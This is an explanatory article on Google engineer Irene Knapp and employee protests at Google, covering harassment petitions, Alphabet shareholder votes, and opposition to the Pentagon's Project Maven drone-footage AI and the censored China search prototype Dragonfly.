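# Irene Knapp and Google employees' opposition to Project Maven and Project Dragonfly

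## Irene Knapp's work and activism at Google

Irene Knapp is a software engineer who worked at Google until 2019 and took an outspoken part in employee protests there. Two of the protests were against Project Maven and Project Dragonfly, and Knapp, who uses the pronoun "they", objected to both projects. Project Maven is a United States Defense Department programme, begun in 2017, that uses artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. Google worked on it under contract until 2019. Project Dragonfly was Google's prototype of a search engine for China that would have followed the state's censorship rules. Knapp began organising during an earlier dispute over diversity and harassment inside the company, when they helped write a petition and spoke at the annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google employees later used both methods against Dragonfly.

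Knapp taught themself to program. By June 2019 they were a senior software engineer working on security and privacy at Google, where they had been for almost five years, according to Decrypted's *Google Workers Rise Up* (2019), a Bloomberg podcast episode centered on an interview with them. They did not work on Project Maven or Project Dragonfly and learned of both from the press, but they could describe at first hand the company and how its staff came to fight with its management.

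### Open debate and the events of 2017

Google had long invited its employees to object. It gave them an unusual amount of internal information, and message boards where they argued about everything from app designs and search results to the kind of kale in the company kitchens. *Decrypted* credits this habit with much of the quality of Google's products, since thousands of good engineers were in effect reviewing one another's work. *Alphabet is under pressure from protesters at its annual meeting* (De Vynck, 2019) describes a workplace where staff at every level could also propose changes to company policy. In 2017 a group of employees set up their own board where colleagues could anonymously report racist or sexist behaviour, and compiled the reports into a weekly e-mail.

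All of this depended on an unwritten understanding that what employees wrote to one another would stay inside the company. That understanding broke down in August 2017, when the press obtained a long essay that James Damore, a Google engineer, had circulated on the internal boards. He argued that men may be better suited than women to some technical jobs. A group of women were already accusing Google of paying them less than men for similar work. Google fired Damore. It also planned town hall meetings for staff, but cancelled them about half an hour before the first because someone had leaked the prepared questions and answers. Knapp welcomed the firing but criticized the company for saying so little to its employees afterwards.

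The leaks did more damage than the essay. McGirt (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Demand Action On Diversity* that internal conversations in which employees had argued against Damore also leaked, and a wave of online abuse followed. Damore and other plaintiffs then sued Google and attached screenshots of internal messages to their complaint. According to Knapp, the screenshots hid the names of people who had agreed with Damore but showed the names of Knapp's friends in full, and many people soon appeared on harassment websites. Knapp told Decrypted that anonymous harassers had targeted Knapp too.

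In 2016, a Google engineer who disagreed with a colleague risked an argument, but after 2017 they also risked strangers publishing their name and perhaps their address. Open debate at the company continued in a reduced form, and the 2018 protests drew on it, but neither side trusted it as much as before. In October 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an all-staff meeting that the company was "genuinely struggling" with transparency and trust, according to Axios' *Google CEO* (2019).

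### The safe-workplace petition

Knapp and several colleagues responded to the harassment with a petition. It asked Google to enforce its code of conduct against harassment consistently and to publish clear rules for how its human resources department investigates complaints, so that people could raise concerns safely. Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment adviser, reported in *Shareholder Proposal Number 8* (2018), a letter to Alphabet's shareholders, that more than 2,000 employees had signed by the spring of 2018. Zevin also relayed a more serious allegation from employees that some opponents of diversity efforts had invited outsiders to harass their colleagues.

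The petition eventually gathered more than 2,500 signatures. Business Insider credits it with new company rules against harassing fellow employees and with guidelines on what information staff could share on internal forums. The petitioners met with upper management, but in the 2019 interview Knapp indicated that, to their knowledge, the matter was still unresolved. Knapp also thought that Google owed its staff more than an ordinary employer would, because the internet had made this kind of harassment possible and Google is a large part of the internet.

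The new guidelines had advantages and drawbacks for anyone who wanted to protest. Limits on what people may share protect employees whose messages might otherwise end up on a hostile website, but they also give management grounds to restrain employees who share information about a secret project. Zevin noted in its letter, without complaint, that managers were trying to assert control over internal communication.

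### Shareholder proposals and supervoting shares

Managers may ignore a petition, but employees who want a public hearing can work with a shareholder. A shareholder proposal is a request to a company that one of its shareholders puts to a vote at the annual meeting. Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) describes Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets. The rule requires a public company in the United States to print a proposal in the materials it sends out before the meeting if the sponsor meets certain conditions and the subject is not one that the company may exclude. Many proposals only recommend or request an action, so a board can decline even after losing the vote. The commission put a revision of the rule on its agenda for 2026, and the signatories of Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's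 *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* fear that it could severely restrict such proposals or abolish the right to make them.

At Alphabet the sponsor of a proposal faces a further obstacle. The company has three classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares, often called supervoting shares, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018) lists about 298.7 million Class A shares and 46.9 million Class B shares in March 2018. The Class B shares were thus under 14 per cent of the voting stock but carried 469 million of the 768 million votes, or 61 per cent. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of them, which gave Page 25.9 per cent of all votes and Brin 25.1 per cent, although Fortune (2017) put their stake at 11 per cent of the equity. A proposal needed a majority of the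 voting power present at the meeting, so the two founders could defeat any proposal by voting together.

### The June 2018 shareholder meeting

On 6 June 2018 Knapp presented a proposal at Alphabet's annual meeting in Mountain View, California, on behalf of Zevin and "concerned employees". Bloomberg's *Google Employees Seek Diversity Pay Link in Rare Annual Meeting Move* (2018) noted that staff rarely commented at these meetings, let alone criticised their own executives. Other employees had helped to draft the proposal, and Liz Fong-Jones, a long-serving engineer who backed it, explained to Bloomberg that "executives can be motivated by money".

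Zevin requested a report on whether it would be feasible to include "sustainability metrics", including the diversity of senior executives, in the measures that determine the chief executive's incentive pay. This was milder than the demand to tie executive pay to diversity that press reports described. Zevin supported the request with figures on how slowly Google's workforce had changed. Over four years, the share of women had risen from 30 to 31 per cent, and the share of underrepresented people of colour from 9 to 10 per cent. Of Google's top 31 executives in 2016, four were women and one was an underrepresented person of colour.

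Knapp's speech described working conditions that the figures could not show. They said that employees who mentored colleagues or did diversity outreach had met with a disorganised range of responses, up to formal reprimand. They also said that harassment and doxxing (the publishing of someone's private details) had damaged productivity, and that the human resources department had not protected minority staff, leaving many employees "feeling unsafe and unable to do our work". Knapp also made a commercial case, telling shareholders that the lack of leadership on diversity "fundamentally hurts the quality of products Alphabet can deliver to users", according to David Meyer of Fortune. Ragan's *Google parent faces backlash over rejecting diversity plan* quotes a longer extract, in which Knapp cited research by the consultancy McKinsey that found companies with the most diverse workforces were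 more likely to earn above-average returns. That is a correlation, and prosperous companies may find it easier to recruit widely. Knapp's testimony about working conditions was the stronger part of the speech, since they and their colleagues had experienced what they described.

The board opposed the proposal on two grounds. The first was that Alphabet already supported diversity, which Zevin dismissed as a pronouncement that employees' experience contradicted. The second, which was harder to answer, was that Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, had no incentive pay to attach a condition to. He had taken a salary of one dollar a year since 2004 and declined all other compensation. Zevin's letter does not address this objection, but it refers to executives in general, and the objection would not have applied to a proposal that covered all of them.

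Shareholders rejected the proposal by 605,452,276 votes to 57,893,994, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2018). The Associated Press (2018) observed that the defeat was no surprise, because the company opposed the proposal and the founders held 51 per cent of the votes. Meyer also thought that the founders' supervoting rights made such proposals "untenable in practice".

For this particular proposal, however, the supervoting shares were not decisive. Page and Brin had about 392 million votes between them. Assuming that they cast all of them as the board recommended, one can subtract them from the votes against and see how the other shareholders divided:

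| Proposal, June 2018 | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights for all shares | 192.4 | 472.5 | 29% | 71% |
| Report on gender pay | 103.8 | 558.5 | 16% | 38% |
| Report on sustainability and diversity metrics (presented by Knapp) | 57.9 | 605.5 | 9% | 21% |
| Disclosure of board members' diversity, including ideological diversity | 13.1 | 649.7 | 2% | 5% |

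The founders' votes defeated the proposal for equal voting rights. Knapp's proposal would have failed even without them, by nearly four to one. The last row is a rival proposal from the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank whose representative said at the same meeting that conservative thinking was unwelcome at Google. Eight years later, at Alphabet's meeting of June 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of that ballot, estimates that only two results would have changed without the ten-vote shares, and one of these was again the proposal for equal voting.

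Employees who go to shareholders therefore have to persuade both the founders and the large body of ordinary investors, and in 2018 Knapp's side persuaded neither. Even so, Knapp said afterwards, "I very much felt heard by stockholders," according to a report carried by WRAL TechWire. John Hennessy, the chairman of the board, also confirmed that Alphabet would consider women and underrepresented people of colour for every new board seat, though this did not commit the company to appointing any of them.

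In November 2018, Knapp joined thousands of Google employees in a walkout over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Management had put out a table of bagels and coffee. Knapp first thought this was a joke, then came to see it as a common management tactic to make dissent look officially approved.

They presented a similar pay proposal for Zevin at the June 2019 meeting, this time with evidence about products. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, Knapp cited its work linking bias in AI systems to the industry's lack of diversity. AI Now had published a study on the subject that April. Fortune (2019) reported its findings that men made up 80 per cent of AI professors, while women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. The researchers blamed the technology's failings both on who builds it and on the data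 used to train it. Facial recognition, for instance, makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. This research supported Knapp's case more directly than McKinsey's because it concerned what Google makes. But the staffing figures show only that the field is mostly male, and do not separate the effect of the people from the effect of the data. A more varied team working with the same skewed photographs might well have built the same faulty system. AI Now was also not a neutral party, since one of its founders, Meredith Whittaker, was a Google researcher who had helped to organise the walkout.

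### After Google

Knapp left later in 2019, citing burnout and retaliation, and announced that activism would become their full-time job. Business Insider reported that, as of their departure, Knapp planned to work on legislation about privacy in advertising and to join Jack Poulson, another former Google employee, whose nonprofit Tech Inquiry was to advise and support activists across the technology industry.

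Two later roles are better documented. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, lists Knapp as chair of the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which gives money to workers who organise in the technology industry, but it gives no dates. A 2024 speaker's biography from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, described Knapp as technology director of Internet Safety Labs and a former member of Google's advertising privacy team. According to the biography, trying to change the system from within had "left much to be desired". Internet Safety Labs is a nonprofit that examines how software affects its users. In 2022 it ran a large survey of the apps that American schools use, and in May 2024 it reported finding advertising based on users' locations on a mathematics games site for children.

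## Project Maven, the employees' protest and Knapp's objection to surveillance

Knapp and their colleagues were still pressing Google over harassment when a second dispute began in early 2018 over the company's work for the Pentagon. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had founded Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan produced 24 years' worth of footage in 2009, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's post *Report Details Government’s Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams*.

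### From drone footage to an analyst's screen

Maven's central task was object detection, which *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the American technology and security think tank SCSP, describes as automatically finding and labelling objects of interest in images and video. The software searched drone footage for things it had learned to recognise from examples labelled by people. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that broke the story, put the initial goal at up to 38 categories of object, including cars, buildings and people. If the software could match an object from one frame to the next, it could also follow it, so an analyst might see a person leave one place and arrive at another.

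The software sent its results to human analysts and did not choose targets or control weapons. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) compares it to a recommendation tool that singled out points of interest, leaving an analyst to decide what they were and whether they mattered. In October 2017 a Google team visited some of the intended users, Air Force data analysts at Beale Air Force Base, according to an internal timeline quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The article also gives the initial focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects".

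### What Google supplied

Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. This arrangement hid Google's involvement from the public. After the leak, a spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that Google was providing open-source interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only," the spokesperson said. In a later statement, Google described the work as "low-res object identification" and said the overarching intent was to save lives.

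This account left out much of Google's involvement. According to the timeline, Google did more than hand over free code, as its engineers were working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who led a team on Google's cloud infrastructure, told the Internet Health Report (2022), a Mozilla publication, that she learned of Maven in late 2017. A colleague warned her that her team would have to help build data centres cut off from outside networks so that Google could process classified information.

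Executives also played down the contract's value. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but a sales executive's e-mail put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. The Intercept also reported that Google expected its revenue from the project to reach $250 million a year. The e-mail is less clear, since it gives that sum as the budget for the programme as it grows, and other companies might have received part of it.

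"Non-offensive" was a fair description of the software itself, but critics worried about what people would do with its output. An analyst who knows that a car is parked outside a particular house can use that to protect a convoy or to direct a missile. The Pentagon announced in 2017 that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State little more than six months after the project began. Those strikes probably did not depend on Google's software, which Air Force analysts were due to start testing only in June 2018, but they showed that Maven's labels could be used for targeting. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer vision in 2022, lists delivering "target detections" among its aims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

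Nolan called the weapon "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind each use of it. A group of academics went further in an open letter quoted by Entrepreneur, warning that the military was "just a short step away" from letting drones kill without human supervision. They were predicting a change in military policy, since analysts and commanders were still part of the process in 2018 and Google's contract did not remove them.

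### The protest inside Google

Employees objected almost as soon as Google signed. An organiser using the pseudonym Kim described the campaign in an interview with Ben Tarnoff, a tech worker and magazine editor. Employees from several teams first took their concerns to Greene and to official channels, where the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed the concerns. The employees then described the project on Google's internal social network. Word spread in late February 2018, and Gizmodo published the story on 6 March.

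The organisers next wrote an open letter to Sundar Pichai. About a hundred people signed on the first night and a thousand within a day. At an all-staff meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. As Kim remembered it, Sergey Brin replied, "Letting you ask that question is the voice that you have." He added that few companies would allow even that. Kim thought this was true but said the reply struck almost everyone who heard it as out of touch, and another five or six hundred people signed by the end of the day.

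The signatories demanded that Google cancel Project Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (quoted in Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*). *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes their objections to "military surveillance" and to "potentially lethal outcomes". They also rejected in advance the defence that Google only made a tool, writing that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Interface's *Labor struggles in (big) tech*, a set of Princeton discussion slides).

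About 3,000 employees had signed by April and nearly 4,000 by the middle of May. By June the total was above 4,600, according to Firstpost. Small groups of employees campaigned with little central direction. One group submitted questions about Maven to every all-staff meeting and got colleagues to vote them up the list. Another made jokes about the project on Google's internal meme generator, and Kim said managers began to count the jokes as a measure of discontent. Terry Winograd, who had supervised Larry Page's doctoral work at Stanford, signed the academics' letter.

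Management responded with more meetings, including three two-hour sessions that anyone at Google could join. Greene and others also held debates with speakers for and against the contract. Kim recalled executives saying that ethics is hard and that they could not stop the business while they worked out where the line was. According to Nolan, some employees supported the work. Others told reporters that it raised questions worth debating. Employees trusted the executives less after the press reported that Maven was part of Google's effort to win JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Greene had described Maven to staff as a small, separate project.

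Gizmodo (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. Firstpost's source counted at least 13. Other accounts put the number in the dozens, but the lower figure is safer because Gizmodo interviewed several of those leaving and learned the contents of an internal document in which they gave their reasons. Some thought that humans should do such potentially lethal work. Others objected to how little executives now told their staff. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," said one of those who resigned.

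No published account describes Knapp as a leader of this protest. The press and former colleagues name other people as organisers, including Meredith Whittaker, who Nolan says wrote the letter.

### Non-renewal and the AI Principles

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune (2018). The decision surprised Kim, who had seen colleagues losing heart. It only partly met the first demand, because Google refused to cancel the existing contract and continued the work until March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company also did not rule out other military AI contracts.

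Google answered the second demand on 7 June with its AI Principles. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics). It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The signatories had asked for a stricter policy. Google said the same day that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and healthcare. In *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026), a Google engineer incorrectly recalls that the principles had forbidden military use altogether.

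The surveillance clause finally led Nolan to leave Google that year. She argued that no treaty defines what surveillance is acceptable, so the norms are whatever powerful governments choose to do. Her criticism is strong, because Google could have continued work very similar to Maven under a generous reading of the clause. Google removed its exclusion of weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to The Next Web.

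### Knapp's objection

In the June 2019 interview with Decrypted, a year after Google's decision, Knapp said that as an engineer they saw Maven differently from most people: "I think most people think bombs. I think surveillance." They said the United States had drones that could watch an entire city at once, and added, "I don't think any government deserves that level of power." They also said they could have joined a defence contractor if they had wanted such work.

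Knapp slightly overdrew the contrast with other people, since the 2018 letter had named surveillance first. But surveillance was Knapp's whole objection. That objection depends on a factual claim about what drones can do, and Knapp was right that the capability exists. An ordinary drone camera covers a small patch of ground chosen by its operator, while a wide-area system records everything across a much larger space. The New Atlantis' *All Activities Monitored*, a review of Arthur Holland Michel's book *Eyes in the Sky*, describes an American system called Gorgon Stare, in which drones or aeroplanes carry huge cameras over areas as large as a major city. After a bombing, an analyst can use such a recording to trace a car back to where it came from, even though nobody had a reason to watch that car at the time.

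Maven did handle imagery of this kind. ECS, the company through which Google held its contract, lists wide-area motion imagery among the types of data for which it fielded algorithms under Maven. It is less certain that Google's own software processed it. "Low-res" could describe wide-area pictures, in which a person is only a few pixels, but it could also describe other drone footage. E-mails that Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised are better evidence. Google had reportedly pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let an analyst click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time. Nolan gave much the same description in 2022, though the e-mails had been public for four years by then. Nobody has shown publicly that Google delivered the tool.

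Google's assurances did not address Knapp's objection. A system that never guides a missile can still record where everyone in a city goes. Human review does not address the objection either, because a shortage of reviewers had limited this surveillance, and software that sorts the footage makes it worth collecting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone looking at the results.

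Knapp goes further than this and would deny the power to any government, for any purpose. The New Atlantis review credits Gorgon Stare with helping to turn the tide against insurgents in Iraq, and someone who accepts that account may prefer strict limits on where the cameras fly to a complete ban. In the interview, Knapp did not say whether such limits would satisfy them. Nolan made a narrower case, about places with no active war, and cited *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on an area of Pakistan where people were afraid to send their children to school or attend funerals. The drones there also fired missiles, so this fear is not evidence of the effects of surveillance alone.

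### Maven after Google

Knapp also doubted that Google had really left Project Maven. They told Decrypted they had a "strong feeling" that the military might have turned to a start-up and that the work was still running on Google's publicly available cloud service. They gave no evidence, and Google declined to comment.

Part of Knapp's account was already on record. Three months earlier, The Intercept (2019) had obtained an e-mail from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker confirmed that Google would not renew the contract, but wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for "some workloads". He said that this meant basic computing, without Google's AI services, and that an internal ethics review had approved the new company. Knapp was therefore right that Google's cloud would have a continuing role,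 at least as planned. Walker did not say whether the new company was a start-up, or how long it would use the service. The distinction between basic computing and AI services matters for Google's share in the work, because renting out servers contributes much less than designing the software that recognises people, but it makes no difference to the people being watched.

Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, lists the start-ups Clarifai and Rebellion Defense among the subcontractors on one ECS contract for Maven, along with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and the data analysis company Palantir. The contract extended beyond drone video to facial recognition and the collection of publicly available information about people's relationships and locations. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft received about $30 million for Maven work that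 began in 2019, and Amazon $20 million for work from 2020.

Palantir became the main industry partner. Its Maven Smart System combines drone and satellite imagery with many other sources on a single map. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. A user can select an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Maven's labels were thus used for targeting on a large scale, as critics had feared in 2018, although Palantir built the system after Google withdrew and people still gave the orders. Google has since agreed to supply its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear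 whether any of its models would be available in Maven.

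## Project Dragonfly, the employees' campaign and the 2019 shareholder meeting

On 1 August 2018, two months after Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, The Intercept, citing leaked documents, revealed that the company was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google had run a censored service there from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, saying it could no longer censor its results. Many employees had joined with that decision in mind. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about the new project.

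### What Dragonfly would have done

Dragonfly was a censored search app for Android phones and iPhones. It would remove from the first page of results any website that the Great Firewall, China's internet filter, already blocked, and show a notice that some results might be missing because of legal requirements. The removed sites would have included the BBC and Wikipedia. If the query itself was on a blacklist, the app would return nothing. The blacklists also covered image search, spelling correction and suggested searches, so the app would not steer anyone towards a forbidden subject. According to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018), the blacklisted terms included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize".

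To compile the list of banned websites, the engineers studied what people in China searched for on 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. The site passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, the country's most popular search engine. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* reports that the engineers took these queries and looked up the websites that Google would show for the same words. A tool called BeaconTower then checked which of those sites the Great Firewall blocked. The engineers collected thousands of banned sites this way and built the list into the prototype.

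The prototype also linked each person's searches to their phone number. Google planned to run the service with a Chinese partner, whose data centres would probably be in Beijing or Shanghai, and the joint venture's staff would have been able to update the blacklists. Ron Deibert, director of the research group Citizen Lab, told The Intercept that companies in China must give security agencies user data on request. People who searched for banned subjects could therefore have been interrogated or detained.

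Sources told The Intercept that, besides hiding information, the app appeared to replace weather and air pollution data with figures from a source in Beijing, and one of them feared that the figures would understate the toxins in the air. Most of what the public knows about Dragonfly's design comes from leaked documents and anonymous sources, and Google could have changed the design before a launch.

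### The dispute over the privacy review

Legal, privacy and security teams at Google review every new product before launch. In January 2017 the company assigned Dragonfly's privacy review to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. He later became the first person directly involved in the project to speak about it on the record, in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*.

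Zunger and his colleagues wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that the Chinese state would expect Google to function as part of its system of policing and surveillance. In China, they wrote, Google would find it difficult or impossible to challenge a government request in court, refuse to build a tool made for surveillance, or tell users what might happen to their data, all of which it could do in Europe or North America.

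According to Zunger, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. The reviewers planned to check, among other things, whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data. "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," Beaumont replied, as Zunger remembered it. Zunger expected to discuss the report with Pichai and other senior executives, but they met in late June 2017 without him or the security team, because nobody had notified him or the team. He thought this was deliberate. Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly corroborated his account of Beaumont, who did not respond to requests for comment.

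Google (2018) responded on 29 November, the day the story appeared. A spokesperson called Dragonfly "an exploratory project" and said that the company had consulted many privacy and security engineers, as it always did. The spokesperson added that a full privacy review would come before any launch, but that development had never reached that point. MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says* also quotes Heather Adkins, Google's director of security and privacy, who had worked on Dragonfly and wrote, "I saw no sidelining whatsoever."

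Much of Google's statement is compatible with Zunger's account. The company did consult his team, but he complained that executives then kept it away from the decision-makers. Adkins contradicted him directly, but Zunger left in 2017, so she may have been describing a later stage. His version gained support in December, when The Intercept reported that Dragonfly's engineers had used the 265.com searches without telling the privacy team. Company rules required privacy staff to review that kind of analysis.

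### From the leak to Congress

By mid-August 2018, about 1,400 employees had signed a letter protesting Dragonfly. Google had published its AI Principles only two months earlier, and the signatories wrote that the secret project showed "the Principles alone are not enough" (Fortune, 2018). They asked for transparency and "a seat at the table", and said they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Managers had warned some Dragonfly staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with colleagues.

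The secrecy may have extended to Google's founders. Sergey Brin, who had pressed for the withdrawal from China in 2010, told employees in August that he had known nothing about Dragonfly before the leak. But three sources said Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin wanted to return to China and had said so to Chinese officials. Managers forbade the staff to raise the matter with Brin.

In September Jack Poulson, the research scientist whose nonprofit Knapp later planned to join, said he was one of about five people who had resigned over Dragonfly. Pichai first defended the project publicly in October, calling it an experiment that Google might never launch. His description puzzled employees who worked on it, because managers had told them to have the app ready between January and April 2019. They understood that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China,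 which had slowed the approval Google needed from Beijing.

On 27 November 2018, Google employees published an open letter demanding that the company cancel Dragonfly. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that Amnesty International held protests worldwide the same day. Hundreds of employees eventually signed the letter with their full names and job titles, among them "Irene Knapp, Software Engineer". The letter is Knapp's earliest recorded statement on Dragonfly. Knapp knew the risk of signing publicly because, a year earlier, they had seen strangers harass colleagues whose names had leaked.

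The signatories wrote that their opposition was "not about China" and that they objected to any technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable. They argued that Google would be complicit in human rights abuses if the Chinese government had ready access to user data, and that surveillance was already harming Uyghurs, students and advocates of women's rights. They also argued that Dragonfly would set a precedent, making it harder for Google to refuse similar concessions to other governments. Human rights groups endorsed the employees' message in Citizen Lab's *Open Letter*.

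Pichai testified before the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December. He acknowledged "an internal effort" but said that "right now" Google had no plans to launch a search service in China and was not discussing a launch with the Chinese government. He did not rule out a launch in the future.

The Intercept reported that by then the work had largely stopped. The privacy team had learned about the 265.com searches from the press in August and had confronted the executives in charge. Google then barred Dragonfly's engineers from using the data. The engineers instead used Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these differed too much from searches inside China to be useful. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. MeriTalk's *Google Mum on Report Firm is Ending Dragonfly Project* notes that a spokesperson would neither confirm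 nor deny this account.

De Vynck (2019) attributes the shelving of Dragonfly to the leak and the employees' rebellion. The Intercept's account adds a more specific cause, the privacy team's power to enforce company rules that petitioners could only appeal to. But without the leak, that team would not have known there was anything to stop.

### The search of the code

Some employees did not trust Google's assurances and began to monitor the company's code. None of them worked on Dragonfly, but they could see the code for its two apps on Google's internal systems. The Intercept (2019) reported in March that the employees had counted about 500 changes to the code in December and more than 400 between January and February. They also found that the company still budgeted for about 100 workers on the project. They took this as a sign that development was continuing.

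The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Since August 2017 the code had changed about 150 to 500 times a month. December was therefore as busy as any month in that period, but 400 changes over two months would average 200 a month, near the bottom of the range. That fits a project that was winding down. Sources familiar with Dragonfly gave the same explanation, saying managers had told the engineers to finish their current tasks before moving to other teams.

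Google replied that the employees' suspicion was "wholly inaccurate" and that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly", in a statement quoted by Futurism. This was hard to reconcile with hundreds of changes to the code, unless Google did not count finishing old tasks as work on the project. Google had also given its staff a doubtful account of the slowdown. Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives in charge, wrote to the team in December that management had said in July that it could not make much progress. According to The Intercept, however, the head of search had told engineers in July to prepare the app so that Google could deploy it quickly.

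Six employees had resigned since December, partly over Dragonfly and how Google's leaders had handled it. One of them, Colin McMillen, had signed the open letter. He expected the company to try again in a year or two under another name.

### Knapp's argument from neutrality

Knapp explained their own objection to Dragonfly in the June 2019 interview with Decrypted. Knapp said that Google's employees held the search results page to a very high standard of neutrality, under which it should "reflect the world as it is". Knapp conceded that this was "not the only possible moral choice", but said that Google had made it consistently and built its reputation on it. They had seen a version of the Dragonfly results page for a search on Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989. Knapp recalled that the first result was something about the "myth" of Tiananmen, to the effect that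 the killings had not happened. Knapp asked "who do you trust?" if people could not rely on Google for the truth.

Knapp was describing the page from memory and qualified their account of the first result with "I believe". The Intercept's reports describe missing websites and empty pages but do not mention a page that denied the killings. The filter could still have produced one without anybody at Google writing it, because if the app removes every site that describes an event accurately, a site that denies the event can become the top result. The reported substitution of pollution data would have broken Knapp's standard more directly, because the app would have presented a government's figures as fact.

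The argument is weakest in the word "consistently", because Google had censored its Chinese results for four years before 2010. It also removes results elsewhere. Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019) describes a team that responds to governments' requests about search 24 hours a day. Google had therefore already made exceptions to Knapp's standard. Dragonfly would still have been a much larger exception, because it would have withheld whole subjects chosen by the Chinese government.

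The surveillance argument in the open letter applies even to a neutral search engine, because perfectly accurate results would still endanger users if the police could read their queries. Google could have partly answered that argument by not linking searches to phone numbers and storing no records in China, but the censored results would have violated Knapp's standard just as much. The precedent argument is harder to assess because it is a prediction, and Google never launched the app that would have tested it. Knapp and the other signatories also warned that censorship would "destabilize the ground truth" on which public debate depends, which is close to what Knapp said seven months later.

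Some colleagues disagreed, telling management and one another that serving China's huge population fitted Google's mission to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful". Alphabet similarly told its shareholders that "a society with more information is better off than one with less." This is a serious reply to Knapp, because Google's search engine was already unavailable to most people in China, and a censored version could still have answered their questions about medicine or engineering. Even Zunger hoped Google would end up with a version that did some good for ordinary people there. But the reply does little to answer the surveillance argument, because giving most users useful answers would not protect anyone who searched for a banned subject.

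### The shareholder meeting of 19 June 2019

Eight days after the interview appeared, Alphabet's shareholders met in Sunnyvale, California. Knapp presented the proposal on executive pay. Tyler Holsclaw, a fellow Google employee who had also signed the open letter, presented the one on Dragonfly.

Holsclaw's proposal asked Alphabet to publish a human rights impact assessment by 30 October 2019. The assessment, a study of how a product could harm people's rights, would have examined "the actual and potential impacts of censored Google search in China". Azzad Asset Management, an investment firm, was the lead sponsor, and the nonprofit Open MIC helped develop the proposal. According to NECN, Holsclaw told the meeting that China already used surveillance data to crush dissent and that Google's technology "could give China data that it wouldn't otherwise get". The second point addressed the objection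 that Chinese companies were already collecting such data.

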